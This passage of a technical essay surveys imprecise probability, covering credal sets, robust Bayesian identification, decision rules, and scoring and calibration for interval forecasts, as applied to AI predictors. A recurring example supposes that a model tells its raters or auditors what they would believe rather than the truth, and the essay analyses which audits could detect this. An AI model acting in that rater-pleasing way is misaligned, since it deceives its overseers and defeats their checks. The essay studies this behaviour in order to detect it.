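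Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that the range of posterior means converges to the true identified set if that set is an interval or, more generally, convex. If the set has gaps, the range converges to the smallest convex set that contains it. They assume that the identified set is bounded and changes continuously with φ near the true value, and that the posterior for φ concentrates on that value. They also make the technical assumptions that the prior for φ has no point masses and that the ends of the set do not vary too wildly under the posterior. The survey meets all these assumptions. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* proves a related consistency result for the posterior of the identified set itself, without assuming a parametric form for φ.

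The robust region works as a confidence interval for the whole identified set only if the ends of the set also depend smoothly on φ. This can fail in the reminder example, where the lower end is the larger of two lower bounds. The lower end has a kink where the two bounds are equal, and the proof does not apply there.

The method avoids the inertia that very wide credal sets can show under informative data, because all members of the class share one prior for φ and the data update it in the same way for each. But using a single prior for φ makes the method unsuitable as a full report of ignorance when data are scarce. Giacomini and Kitagawa take this prior as given, on the grounds that its influence disappears in large samples. With 20 respondents, a statistician would also have to vary it, as in the previous section.

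One can also fairly object that the class includes priors nobody holds, such as certainty that every silent person would say no. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* examines a compromise that keeps a single prior but gives some probability w to an assumption such as "silent people resemble respondents". In the survey without the reminder, no data can change w if the prior treats it as independent of φ, so the arbitrary choice becomes the choice of w. Giacomini and Kitagawa recommend reporting the robust results next to or instead of the ordinary ones, but they do not claim that everyone should use many priors. In their application, a standard model of monetary policy, every reported 90 per cent robust region included zero. When they restricted only the signs of some effects, the ordinary Bayesian results came largely from the unrevisable prior.

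### What would settle the rater question

In the rater example, φ is the rate at which the model answers checkable items correctly. Every value of φ is compatible both with H1 (the model reports the truth) and with H2 (it reports what its raters would believe). The identified set for "H1 is true" therefore always contains both yes and no, and the class gives H1 every probability from 0 to 1, whether the record has 10 items or 10,000. Unlike the earlier range of 0.1 to 0.9, this range doesn't depend on anyone's choice of limits. But it leaves out any argument from simplicity, which belongs to the unrevisable part.

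The same record can nearly settle a different question, which is how often the model's answers are true overall. Suppose raters can check 99 per cent of the items the model will ever answer, and it is right on 95 per cent of those. By the survey calculation, its overall share of true answers is between 0.9405 and 0.9505, however it behaves on the remaining 1 per cent. A predictor could truthfully report this narrow range without having any information about whether the model would report a tampered camera.

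To identify H1, one needs observations to which H1 and H2 give different probabilities. The table compares some candidates, assuming the model slips on one item in twenty:

| New observation | Probability that the model agrees with the raters under H1 | Same under H2 |
|---|---|---|
| Item the raters judge correctly | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Item the raters get wrong, truth later established | 0.05 | 0.95 |
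| Item of unknown truth, raters wrong on 10% of such items | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Asking the model if it reports the truth, when the raters believe it does | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Auditing items where the truth differs from what raters believe settles the question, because φ then determines which hypothesis is correct and no part of the prior remains unrevisable. For normative questions, it is unclear whether any observation could serve as the audit.

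If the model disagreed with its raters on 14 per cent of the items whose truth nobody ever learns, this would favour H1, but only if we knew both how often the raters are wrong and how often the model makes mistakes. A rater-pleasing model that makes mistakes on 14 per cent of these harder items would produce the same rate of disagreement.

Audits also cannot distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same results on the audited items. Let H3 be the hypothesis that the model reports what the auditors would conclude. H1 and H3 predict the same answer on every item where the audit is correct. Audits can therefore refute H2 and still leave the choice between H1 and H3 to the prior. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues describes this situation, with the auditor as the evaluator. Better auditors reduce the number of items on which H1 and H3 differ, but audits cannot settle the choice between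 them while any such items remain.

### Detecting an answer that comes from the prior

If the hypotheses are written down, one can check directly whether two of them give every possible dataset the same probability. Comparing the posterior with the prior is less reliable, because the posterior for a coin may stay at 0.5 after 10,000 informative tosses, and Anna's opinion about q moved a long way without any direct evidence.

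Giacomini and Kitagawa propose a measure of how much the choice of an unrevisable prior narrows the answer:

1 − (width of the ordinary credible region) / (width of the robust credible region).

In a very large survey, this measure is 1 − 0.18/0.20 = 0.10 for the uniform prior on q and 0.84 for Beta(60, 40). It works well for a continuous quantity but can mislead on a yes-or-no question. With an even prior on H1, a 90 per cent credible region must include both yes and no, as the robust region does. The measure is then 0, although the reported probability of 0.5 comes entirely from the prior. For such questions, the range of posterior probabilities is a better guide.

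Another test is to vary the prior, as in robust Bayesian analysis, and check whether the answers converge as data accumulate. The Beta(60, 40) and Beta(40, 60) priors for q give posterior means of about 0.60 and 0.56 for the population share, and the gap is the same whether 1,000 or 100,000 people are contacted. This lasting gap shows that the prior matters. Agreement would show much less, because two statisticians who both assume that silent people resemble respondents will converge on 0.6.

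These tests are harder to apply to a neural network that approximates a posterior. Its prior is implicit in its architecture, training data and training procedure, so nobody can hold the revisable part fixed while varying the rest. Giacomini and Kitagawa's calculation also requires an explicit model to find the identified set for each value of φ. Retraining the network from a different random start mainly reveals approximation errors, as the earlier example of ten identical answers showed.

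A set-valued answer also does not necessarily show that the prior decided the question. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) proposes that a Scientist AI report a set of probabilities when its answer could influence the event it is about. Otherwise, the set shrinks to the single posterior probability. Under this proposal, a predictor with an even prior would still answer 0.5 to the rater question.

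A more promising approach is to query the predictor for two likelihoods of each answer, one assuming the model reports the truth and the other assuming it reports what the raters believe. If the two are equal for every item in the record, the record cannot have changed the odds. The same queries about items not yet collected would show which ones are worth auditing. But if the predictor systematically overstates the ratio of the likelihoods by only 0.1 per cent per item, the error over 10,000 checkable items multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and a question looks settled even though the record contains no evidence about it.

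The queries also require somebody to have thought of the rival hypothesis. If the only listed alternative to H1 is that the model answers at random, checkable items favour H1 overwhelmingly. Rivals can always be generated by taking a hypothesis and changing only its predictions about cases nobody has observed. Even for the well-tested coin, this produces the hypothesis that the coin will land heads every time from tomorrow. A predictor that gave every such rival equal standing would report ignorance about almost everything, so it has to judge which rivals to take seriously, and it cannot make that judgement from the data it already has.

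## Choosing an action from a set of probabilities

Suppose an action has a value of +1 if it is harmless and −10 if it is harmful, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If harm has probability p, the action's expected value is (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p, so a person with a single probability should act whenever p is below 1/11, or about 0.09. Now suppose the person has a credal set in which the probability of harm ranges from 0.01 to 0.30. The action's expected value then ranges from 0.89 down to −2.3. Acting is better than doing nothing under some members of the set and worse under others, and the set includes no ranking of its members.

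The difficulty is that the interval contains 1/11, not that it is wide. An interval from 0.10 to 1 would determine the choice, since every probability in it favours doing nothing. The narrower interval from 0.08 to 0.10 would not, because it includes values on both sides of 1/11.

### Four decision rules

Under maximin, an agent chooses the option with the highest lower expectation. Acting has a lower expectation of −2.3 and doing nothing has 0, so the agent does nothing. With these payoffs, the agent acts only if the upper probability of harm is below 1/11.

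The Hurwicz mixture also takes the best case into account. It weights each option's lower expectation by α and its upper expectation by 1 − α, and chooses the option with the highest total. Setting α to 1 gives maximin. For acting, the total is −2.3α + 0.89(1 − α), which is positive if α is below about 0.28. Evidence about harm can't determine α, because α expresses how cautious someone wants to be.

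Two other rules only exclude options and may leave several. E-admissibility, which Levi proposed, permits an option if it has the highest expected value under at least one member of the set. Maximality, which Walley favoured, permits an option unless another option has a higher expected value under every member. Both rules permit either acting or doing nothing.

They can disagree when there are three options. Suppose a small trial of the action pays 0.3 if harmless and −4 if harmful:

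| | Acting | Trial | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of expected values | −2.3 to 0.89 | −0.99 to 0.26 | 0 |
| Maximin | No | No | Yes |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.2 | Yes | No | No |
| E-admissibility | Permitted | Excluded | Permitted |
| Maximality | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Acting is better than the trial if p is below 0.104, and doing nothing is better than the trial if p is above 0.070. The trial is therefore never the best option, but maximality still permits it because neither rival is better under every member of the set. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, remark that the two rules normally agree when the set of probabilities is closed and convex. The interval here is both, yet the rules disagree, so that condition is not enough. The rules would agree if one could also choose at random. Acting with probability 1/3, and otherwise doing nothing,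 has a higher expected value than the trial under every member, so maximality would then exclude the trial too.

### The axioms behind maximin

The best-known justification of maximin comes from two economists. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which appeared in a journal in 1989, start from a person's preferences between acts, without assuming that the person has a set of probabilities. An act assigns a result to every possible state of the world, and a mixture of two acts gives a chance of one and otherwise the other. They prove that a person chooses by maximin, for some closed and convex set of distributions, exactly when the preferences meet five conditions:

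- The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
- If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g and another is worse.
- An act that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall.
- Mixing two acts with the same constant payoff, in the same proportions, never changes which of them is better.
- If two acts are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.

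If the person is also not indifferent between all acts, the preferences determine the set uniquely.

The condition about constant payoffs weakens the Bayesian axiom of independence. Under full independence, a preference between two acts must stay the same when both are mixed with any third act. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this ignores hedging. Suppose the probability of an event H lies between 0.1 and 0.8. A contract that pays 10 if H happens has a lower expectation of 1, and one that pays 10 if H does not happen has a lower expectation of 2, so maximin ranks the contract against H higher. Now mix each contract half and half with the contract against H. The contract against H is unchanged, but the contract on H becomes a mixture with an expected value of 5 under every probability in the set. The preference reverses, which violates independence. Mixing with a constant payoff cannot cause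 such a reversal because a constant payoff does not hedge against anything.

The theorem shows which choices fit maximin, but it does not determine which set a predictor should report. The set in the theorem comes from a person's preferences, and someone who knows a lot but dislikes uncertainty could have the same preferences as someone who knows little.

### Two bets that together guarantee a gain

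Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that there is no acceptable way to act on a set of probabilities, so a perfectly rational agent must have a single probability for each proposition. He imagines an agent who is offered a bet against a proposition H and a bet on H, one straight after the other. Each bet wins 15 dollars if it is correct and loses 10 otherwise, so taking both guarantees a gain of 5 dollars. The agent knows about both offers in advance, cares only about money and learns nothing about H between them.

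If H has probability p, the bet against H has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars and the bet on H has an expected value of 25p − 10 dollars. The first is positive when p is below 0.6 and the second when p is above 0.4, so an agent with a single probability takes at least one of the bets. Elga's other agent assigns H the interval from 0.1 to 0.8, so the expected value ranges from −5 to 12.5 dollars for the bet against H and from −7.5 to 10 dollars for the bet on H. If this agent applies E-admissibility or maximality to each offer separately, both rules allow it to refuse both bets, even though taking both guarantees a gain of 5 dollars.

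Elga considers several repairs. The agent could bet according to the midpoint of the interval, 0.45, but would then value a ticket that pays 100 dollars if H is true at exactly 45 dollars, and evidence too vague to justify a probability of 0.45 can hardly justify that price. Alternatively, the agent could narrow the interval to 0.6 to 0.8 after refusing the bet against H, and would then take the bet on H. But refusing a bet is not evidence about H, just as putting on a rain poncho is not evidence that it will rain.

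The agent could also keep the same interval and plan to take the bet on H after refusing the bet against H. Elga compares this agent with one who is offered only the bet on H. Both have the same beliefs and the same money at stake, so he thinks rationality cannot require one to take the bet and allow the other to refuse it.

Elga (2012) acknowledges in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the argument does not work against maximin. An agent who has taken the bet against H will also take the bet on H, because a certain 5 dollars is better than a worst case of −5. An agent who has refused the bet against H will also refuse the bet on H. An agent who foresees this is choosing between 5 dollars and nothing, and so takes both bets. But Elga adds that maximin sometimes requires agents to pay to avoid relevant information.

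Levi accepts that refusing both bets can be rational, and argues that an agent need not use the same member of the set for two different choices. This is hard to believe when the agent knows both offers in advance, since refusing both leaves them 5 dollars poorer than accepting both, whether or not H is true.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that imprecise agents can choose reasonably without them. One way is to apply maximality to whole plans. Taking both bets is 5 dollars better than refusing both under every probability in the set, so maximality excludes the plan of refusing both but permits the other three. The agent must then carry out the chosen plan, even though the remaining bet would be optional if considered alone. Elga objects to this, but it seems a smaller problem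 than adopting a probability for which there is no evidence.

Even if Elga is right that each agent should have a single probability, the evidence may not determine which one. He allows that agents with the same evidence may have different probabilities. A predictor could then still inform its users by reporting which probabilities the evidence permits.

### When free evidence looks harmful

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent with a single prior never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. For actions a and possible findings e,

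Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ EV(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) × EV(a | e).

The left side is the expected value of choosing after seeing the evidence, and the right side is the expected value of choosing without it. An agent who sees the evidence can still take the action that seemed best beforehand, and may find a better one.

The theorem fails for sets of probabilities. In an example from Bradley and Steele, urns X and Y hold ten marbles each. Ten marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it, and the agent can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if white. Before the agent learns which urn was chosen, the probability of black is 0.5 under every member of the set, so the bet has an expected value of 1. Learning the urn, whichever it is, dilates the probability of black from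 0.5 to the interval from 0 to 1, and the bet's expected value ranges from −1 to 3.

A maximin agent would refuse the bet after learning which urn it is, and so get 0. The agent anticipates this, so it would pay any amount below 1 to avoid finding out.

Good's theorem does not prevent this, even though it applies to each member of the set. Bradley and Steele explain why by treating the set as a committee. One member is sure that all the black marbles are in X, and would bet on X and refuse on Y. Another is sure that they are all in Y, and would do the opposite. Each would want to learn which urn it is if they could decide alone what to do with the information. But the committee makes the later choice, and if it follows maximin it will refuse the bet whichever urn it is.

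Maximality does better here. Once the agent learns the urn, maximality permits both betting and refusing, so the agent cannot predict which they will do. For the member who is sure that all the black marbles are in X, learning could be worth −0.5, 0, 1 or 1.5, depending on those later choices. Paying a small amount δ to avoid learning is worth 1 − δ, which is more than some of these values and less than others. Maximality therefore permits paying to stay ignorant but does not require it. Bradley and Steele prove that maximality never requires it. Whatever the evidence, the permitted actions include the one that a given member then considers best, so by Good's theorem the highest value that this member could assign to learning is at least the value of not learning.

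They trace the difference between the two rules to the axioms. Maximality drops the requirement that an agent can compare any two options, whereas maximin drops independence. Strong violations of independence lead an agent to pay to avoid information. For example, suppose a fair coin determines whether the agent can choose between the contracts on H and against H. If it lands tails, the agent receives the contract against H, and if it lands heads, the agent may choose either. A maximin agent who sees the toss before choosing will take the contract against H, so it ends up with that contract either way and the arrangement is worth 2. If the agent instead commits before the toss to taking the contract on H if the coin lands heads, the expected value is 5 under every probability in the set. A maximin agent would therefore pay almost 3 to avoid seeing a coin toss unrelated to H.

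These results assume that agents can predict their later choices but not control them. If the agent in the urn example could commit to betting no matter which urn the coin selected, the commitment would be worth 1 under every probability distribution in the set, and the information would do no harm. But the agent would then have to keep the commitment after the update, when breaking it would be the maximin choice.

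### Does a wide set lead to paralysis?

In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni defends indeterminate beliefs together with maximality. One of his examples is whether work towards a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of human extinction. A pause could give safety research time to catch up, but it could also let less careful developers take the lead. Someone who has thought hard about such considerations may find no reason to think a reduction in risk is more likely than an increase, less likely, or equally likely.

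Suspended judgement differs from a probability of 0.5 in how it responds to slight evidence. DiGiovanni supposes that an open letter in favour of a pause grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. Someone whose probability was exactly 0.5 would now lean one way, but the members of a wide set could still disagree. In the harm example, a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favour of "harmless" moves the interval only from 0.01–0.30 to 0.008–0.26. The ratio would have to be above 4.3 to bring every member below 1/11, at which point all four rules would recommend acting.

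Critics find maximality too permissive. DiGiovanni discusses Mogensen's 2020 comparison of a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria with one that grants wishes to sick children. Bed nets may increase population growth, which affects natural resources, wild animals and technology far into the future. Some plausible ways of weighing these effects favour the bed net charity and others favour the wish-granting charity, so maximality permits an impartial donor to give to either. Some philosophers take this as a reason to reject indeterminate beliefs.

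DiGiovanni answers that maximality gives clear advice about ordinary goals, since no plausible distribution makes wandering blindly into the road safer than using the pavement. He attributes the paralysis to trying to weigh all consequences impartially. People can also choose between permitted options for other reasons, such as a duty to address an ongoing moral atrocity. He also argues that disliking a practical conclusion is no reason to change one's beliefs.

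His last point is sound, and it matters for a predictor, which should not narrow its intervals just to make decisions easier. The road example is weaker because it depends on which distributions count as "plausible". Vallinder argued that evidence alone excludes almost nothing. If so, a set based on evidence alone would also contain distributions that favour walking in the road, and DiGiovanni would need judgement as well to exclude them.

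Maximin faces a different objection, that it can give an agent no reason to act. With a vacuous set, acting has a lower expectation of −10 and doing nothing has 0, so the agent never acts, and updating each member of the set won't change this while harm remains possible. If doing nothing could also end in disaster, the agent may have no preference at all. For example, if both options have a worst possible outcome of −1,000, both have a lower expectation of −1,000 under the vacuous set, however unlikely that outcome may seem.

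A less extreme set reduces the problem but does not remove it. If an ε-contamination class with ε = 0.01 includes an outcome of −1,000 only for acting, that outcome takes 10 off the action's lower expectation, far more than the action could gain. The recommendation then depends on which disasters someone thought to list. However, if the evidence confines the probability of harm to between 0.01 and 0.05, acting is the maximin choice under the original payoffs. The complaint is therefore about combining maximin with very wide sets.

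### What the predictor can leave to its user

Seamus Bradley, in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, argues that under severe uncertainty rationality may only be able to rule out some options. He warns against choosing an action because weak evidence makes it look optimal, and wants decision makers to receive and use an adequate account of the uncertainty. A predictor can provide that account without a decision rule. For example, it can report that the probability of harm is between 0.01 and 0.30 without information about what its users stand to gain or lose. A user who would gain 1 if the action is harmless and lose 1 if it is harmful should act under all four rules, because acting has a positive expected value whenever the probability of harm is below 0.5.

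Separate intervals for a user's options can fail to show which option is better, as they did for outcomes in Walley's football example. Suppose a safer version of the original action pays +1 if harmless and −9 if harmful. Its expected value ranges from −2 to 0.9, which overlaps with the original's range of −2.3 to 0.89, so the intervals don't show which is better. But the safer version's expected value is higher by exactly p under every probability in the set. A user who follows maximality therefore needs either the set itself or bounds on the difference in expected value between the two options, which here are 0.01 and 0.30.

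If the only options are the original action and doing nothing, the same report leads to inaction under maximin and to action under a Hurwicz mixture with α = 0.2. The user has to choose between these rules, because the choice depends on how much caution they want, not on how probable harm is.

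## Training and scoring forecasters that report sets

A report that the probability of harm lies between 0.01 and 0.30 helps its user only if the predictor had an incentive to give that interval rather than a narrower or wider one. Developers can create such an incentive for single probabilities with a suitable penalty, but no ordinary penalty works for sets, and most attempts to solve this problem require someone to supply a decision rule.

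### Why honest point forecasts are trainable

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast after the outcome is in. Under the Brier score, which dates from 1950, a forecast of r for rain costs (1 − r)² if it rains and r² if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes that the probability of rain is p therefore expects a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

which is lowest at r = p. A rule is proper if no other report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. Some natural penalties are not proper. If the penalty is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, someone who believes 0.6 expects to pay 0.6(1 − r) + 0.4r = 0.6 − 0.2r, and does best by reporting 1.

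With a strictly proper score, developers can train a network to give honest point forecasts without knowing what it "believes". They adjust it to lower its average Brier penalty over many examples. This average penalty is lowest when the network outputs, for each kind of case, the frequency with which the event happens. The training objective of the proposed Scientist AI is likewise meant to make the Bayesian posterior the best answer. Real training may stop well short of the minimum. Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, note that neural networks are typically uncalibrated, so answers they give with 90 per cent confidence are not right 90 per cent of the time. Scoring also requires a known outcome, so developers can score a predictor's answers about things they can check, but not its answer about a camera if nobody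 has noticed that it was tampered with.

Bets are a worse way to elicit a probability. *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes a bookmaker who must name one price for a contract that pays 1 if an event happens. A gambler who already knows the outcome then chooses whether to buy or sell. The bookmaker's expected loss is again the plain-distance penalty, so the best price is 0 or 1. If the bookmaker may name separate buying and selling prices, as in Walley's theory, the safe choice is to buy at 0 and sell at 1. Anyone who fears a better-informed trading partner would then appear to have a vacuous belief, however much they knew.

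### Why no ordinary score rewards an honest set

Suppose a forecaster's credal set gives rain a probability between 0.5 and 0.7. One might score the interval by averaging the Brier penalties of its two ends, or by counting only the end that turned out better:

| Report | Average of both ends (rain / dry) | Better end only (rain / dry) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 / 0.36 | 0.16 / 0.36 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.17 / 0.37 | 0.09 / 0.25 |
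| 0 to 1 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 / 0 |

Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of rain as 0.5 to 0.7 and is penalized by squared error. If the rule averages the penalties for the two endpoints, the forecaster should report 0.6 instead, because its penalty is 0.01 lower whether or not it rains. If the rule counts only the endpoint closer to the outcome, everyone should report "0 to 1", even someone who knows the exact chance of rain, because that report is never penalized.

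Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that this is not a failure of imagination. No scoring rule for lower and upper probabilities is real-valued, continuous and strictly proper. In more detail, the following conditions cannot all hold:

- The penalty is a single real number that depends only on the report and on whether the event happens.
- Small changes in the report make only small changes in the penalty.
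- Some forecasters have imprecise beliefs.
- A forecaster never gives a report if another one does at least as well in every outcome and better in some.
- Every coherent state of belief, precise or imprecise, makes its own honest report the uniquely best one.

We can see why by plotting each report as a point whose horizontal coordinate is its penalty if the event happens and whose vertical coordinate is its penalty if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, the single-number reports form a curve from (1, 0) to (0, 1) that bends towards the origin. If an interval's point lay below this curve, some forecaster with a single probability would expect to do better by reporting the interval, and the rule would no longer be proper for single probabilities. The interval's point must therefore lie on or above the curve, where some point on the curve is at least as low in both coordinates. This means that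 for every interval there is a single number that does at least as well whether or not the event happens. Continuity matters because without it the curve could have gaps, and neither step of the argument applies to an interval whose point lies in a gap.

The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield argues that if beliefs are rational only in so far as they aim at accuracy, or closeness to the truth, then accuracy cannot require anyone to hold a set of probabilities when some single probability is guaranteed to be at least as accurate. This conflicts with Joyce's view that thin evidence can require imprecise beliefs. Joyce has argued both that accuracy makes credences rational and that credences should be sets. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly generalised version of the 2012 theorem to argue that he cannot keep both views.

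The argument is strong against anyone who accepts that only accuracy matters and that a single number can measure it. But it doesn't determine which single probability to adopt. With the average-of-ends penalty, every number from about 0.29 to 0.71 gets a lower penalty than "0 to 1" in either outcome, and accuracy gives no reason to choose one of them over the rest. Someone who thinks that beliefs must also fit the evidence can accept the theorem and still object that nothing in the evidence supports 0.5, or 0.6, for H1 (the hypothesis that the model in the rater example reports the truth).

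Another reply, from Jason Konek, is to make the score depend on the forecaster's attitude to the worst case, expressed by the weight α in the Hurwicz mixture, so that no single rule has to suit every attitude. Heitzig treats the difficulty of scoring sets as a constraint on the architecture he proposes for a predictor that reports them.

### Supplying a decision rule

A forecaster with a credal set may expect one report to score better than another under some distributions in the set and worse under others. It then needs a decision rule just to choose what to report.

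Schervish and colleagues score single numbers with an ordinary strictly proper rule and ask which numbers a forecaster with a set of probabilities would consider permissible to submit. Under E-admissibility, the permissible numbers are exactly those in the set, because for each probability in the set, submitting that probability uniquely gives the best expected score. Under maximality, numbers in any gaps in the set are permissible too, so a forecaster whose set contained only 0.2 and 0.6 could also submit any number in between. Both results hold for every strictly proper score.

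A forecaster that uses maximin to choose its report gives a single number instead of its set. Under the Brier rule, a forecast of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, and any other forecast risks a larger one. A maximin forecaster therefore reports 0.5 if its set includes 0.5, and otherwise the end of its interval nearest to 0.5. Schervish and colleagues give another strictly proper rule, with penalties of 1 − 3r² + 2r³ if the event happens and 2r³ if it doesn't. Under that rule, the forecast with the same penalty either way is about 0.577. A maximin forecaster who knew nothing about H1 would report 0.5 under the Brier rule and about 0.577 under the other, and a reader couldn't tell from either number that the forecaster knew nothing.

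Under the first two decision rules, the forecaster supplies the rule itself. The method identifies the forecaster's set if the forecaster is sincere, but the score doesn't discourage it from always answering "0 to 1". The score penalizes only the number it finally submits, so it can claim without penalty that many others were permissible.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, add a decision maker who turns the reported set into a decision, for example by averaging its members or taking the worst case. If the forecaster knew the exact method, it could submit any set that leads to the same result. For a decision maker who always uses the midpoint, 0.6 is as good as "0.5 to 0.7". The decision maker therefore announces only a probability distribution over several methods. Singh and colleagues show that a score randomised in this way can be strictly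 proper for credal sets.

A simplified version for rain shows how it works. After the report, a fair coin decides whether the decision maker uses the lower or the upper end of the interval, and the forecaster pays the Brier penalty on that end. The forecaster applies the same method to its own belief, so it evaluates the lower end with a probability of 0.5 and the upper end with 0.7:

| Report | Expected penalty, lower end | Expected penalty, upper end | Average |
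|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The honest interval is now best. Answering "0 to 1" is expensive because the coin always selects an extreme forecast.

This is consistent with the theorem. Averaged over the coin toss, the penalties are the same as in the average-of-ends rule above, under which reporting 0.6 lowers the penalty by 0.01 whatever the weather. The honest interval does better only because the forecaster uses a different probability in each branch. A neural network trained to lower the penalties it actually receives would instead learn to give the same number for both ends. In this simple form, the method can elicit an interval from a forecaster that already has one and adopts the decision maker's rule, but training with it cannot create an interval.

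Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, score a reported set by the loss an agent suffers after acting on it. The agent supplies a loss function and picks the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss over the set, which is maximin expressed in losses. To summarise many such losses, they use a data model, which describes how the data arise. Their main example resembles tossing a series of coins with different biases, and the forecaster's task is to keep the expected loss low under the worst of these biases.

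Suppose carrying an umbrella incurs a loss of 1, getting wet incurs a loss of 4, and the chance of rain varies from day to day between 0.1 and 0.2. If an honest forecaster reports "0.1 to 0.2", the agent leaves the umbrella at home, and the expected loss is at most 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. If a forecaster gives the vacuous answer, "0 to 1", the agent carries the umbrella every day, for a loss of 1. This higher loss discourages excessive caution. But if the chance of rain sometimes exceeded 0.25, the agent would also carry the umbrella after an honest report, and the two reports would score equally.

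A report of 0.05 also leads the agent to leave the umbrella at home, so it gets the same score as the honest interval. A forecaster that knows the loss function in advance may therefore not need to report a set. Fröhlich and Williamson show that it may need to if it does not know the loss function. Say the chance of rain varies between 0.1 and 0.6. A walker loses 1 by carrying an umbrella and 2 by getting wet, and a farmer loses 1 by watering a field and 2 if it stays dry. To minimize their worst-case expected losses, the walker should carry the umbrella and the farmer should water. A single forecast would have to be above 0.5 for the walker to carry the umbrella and below 0.5 for the farmer to water, but the honest interval leads to both actions.

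Fröhlich and Williamson's proposal can train a network, because the losses come from data and an action. But the set that scores best under it describes variation in the weather rather than ignorance about it. They leave aside how to also model ignorance, which they consider an open problem. The rater question has no sequence of varying chances for such a set to describe.

### Guarantees that need no prior

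Instead of rewarding honest reports, one can check whether reported intervals are reliable. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* is one recent work to define calibration for intervals. For *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), a series of interval forecasts is calibrated if

sum of the lower probabilities ≤ number of events that happened ≤ sum of the upper probabilities.

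A forecaster who says "0.2 to 0.3" on 100 days passes if it rains on 20 to 30 of them. A forecaster who always says "0 to 1" passes whatever happens, so the test must be combined with a preference for narrow intervals. Totals can also hide errors. A forecaster who says "0.9 to 1" on 50 days that all stay dry and "0 to 0.1" on 50 days when it always rains still passes, because the permitted total is 45 to 55 rainy days and the actual total is 50. Checking the two groups separately would reveal the errors.

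For single probabilities, good scores and calibration go together. Fröhlich and Williamson show that this isn't always true for sets. In the first umbrella example, a forecast of 0.05 gets the best possible score even though it rains on at least 10 per cent of days.

Both checks need outcomes. Martin points out that a forecast of a future observation can be compared with what happens, but we typically never learn the true value of an unknown parameter. One can still test the procedure by asking how often it would mislead its users over many datasets. Martin's possibilistic inferential models start from vacuous prior information and pass such a test by construction.

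The construction works with a statistical model but no prior. For each possible value θ of the unknown, one computes its relative likelihood, which is the likelihood of θ divided by the highest likelihood of any value. The plausibility π(θ) is the probability that data generated under θ would give θ a relative likelihood as low as the observed one or lower. The upper probability of a hypothesis is the largest plausibility of any value it contains, and its lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability of its negation. The validity property is that, for every θ and every α between 0 and 1,

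probability, if θ is true, that π(θ) ≤ α is at most α.

So a false hypothesis receives a lower probability of 0.95 or more in at most 5 per cent of datasets. By the false confidence theorem, continuous posterior distributions cannot guarantee this for every hypothesis.

Suppose a coin lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses, and the hypothesis is that its bias toward heads exceeds 0.5. A bias of exactly 0.5 would produce a result at least this uneven with probability 352/1,024, or 0.34, and lower biases are less plausible. The hypothesis therefore gets an interval from 0.66 (1 − 0.34) to 1, whereas a uniform prior would give it a probability of 0.89.

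The rater example is a favorable case for the method. On checkable items, H1 and H2 (the model reports what its raters would believe) have the same likelihood, so both have a plausibility of 1 and the interval for H1 stays at 0 to 1 after any number of items. After three audited items on which the model repeats the raters' mistake, the plausibility of H1 falls to 0.05³, so its interval is 0 to 0.000125. Updating the vacuous set member by member could not produce both results.

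The method that gives this guarantee ignores prior information even when there is some, and Martin concedes that complete ignorance is arguably rare in practice. Its intervals always reach 0 or 1, so they cannot express a judgement such as "between 0.4 and 0.6". The method also depends on the statistical model. In the earlier case of misspecification, where a model gave 60 true answers on 100 audited items, the method would give H1 the same near-certainty as Bayes' rule did, because H1 is the better of two bad explanations.

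Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about the next observation instead of a parameter. It returns every value that would not be unusual compared with the data already collected, according to a measure of unusualness that the user chooses. Caprio (2025) explains in *Towards cardinal uncertainty quantification in AI* that the returned region contains the next observation with probability at least 1 − α if the observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption fails if someone starts to tamper with the cameras.

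### Neural networks that output sets

Ordinary scores do not reward reporting a set, so builders usually get one indirectly. They fit several ordinary models, each with a single probability distribution, and the differing distributions form the set.

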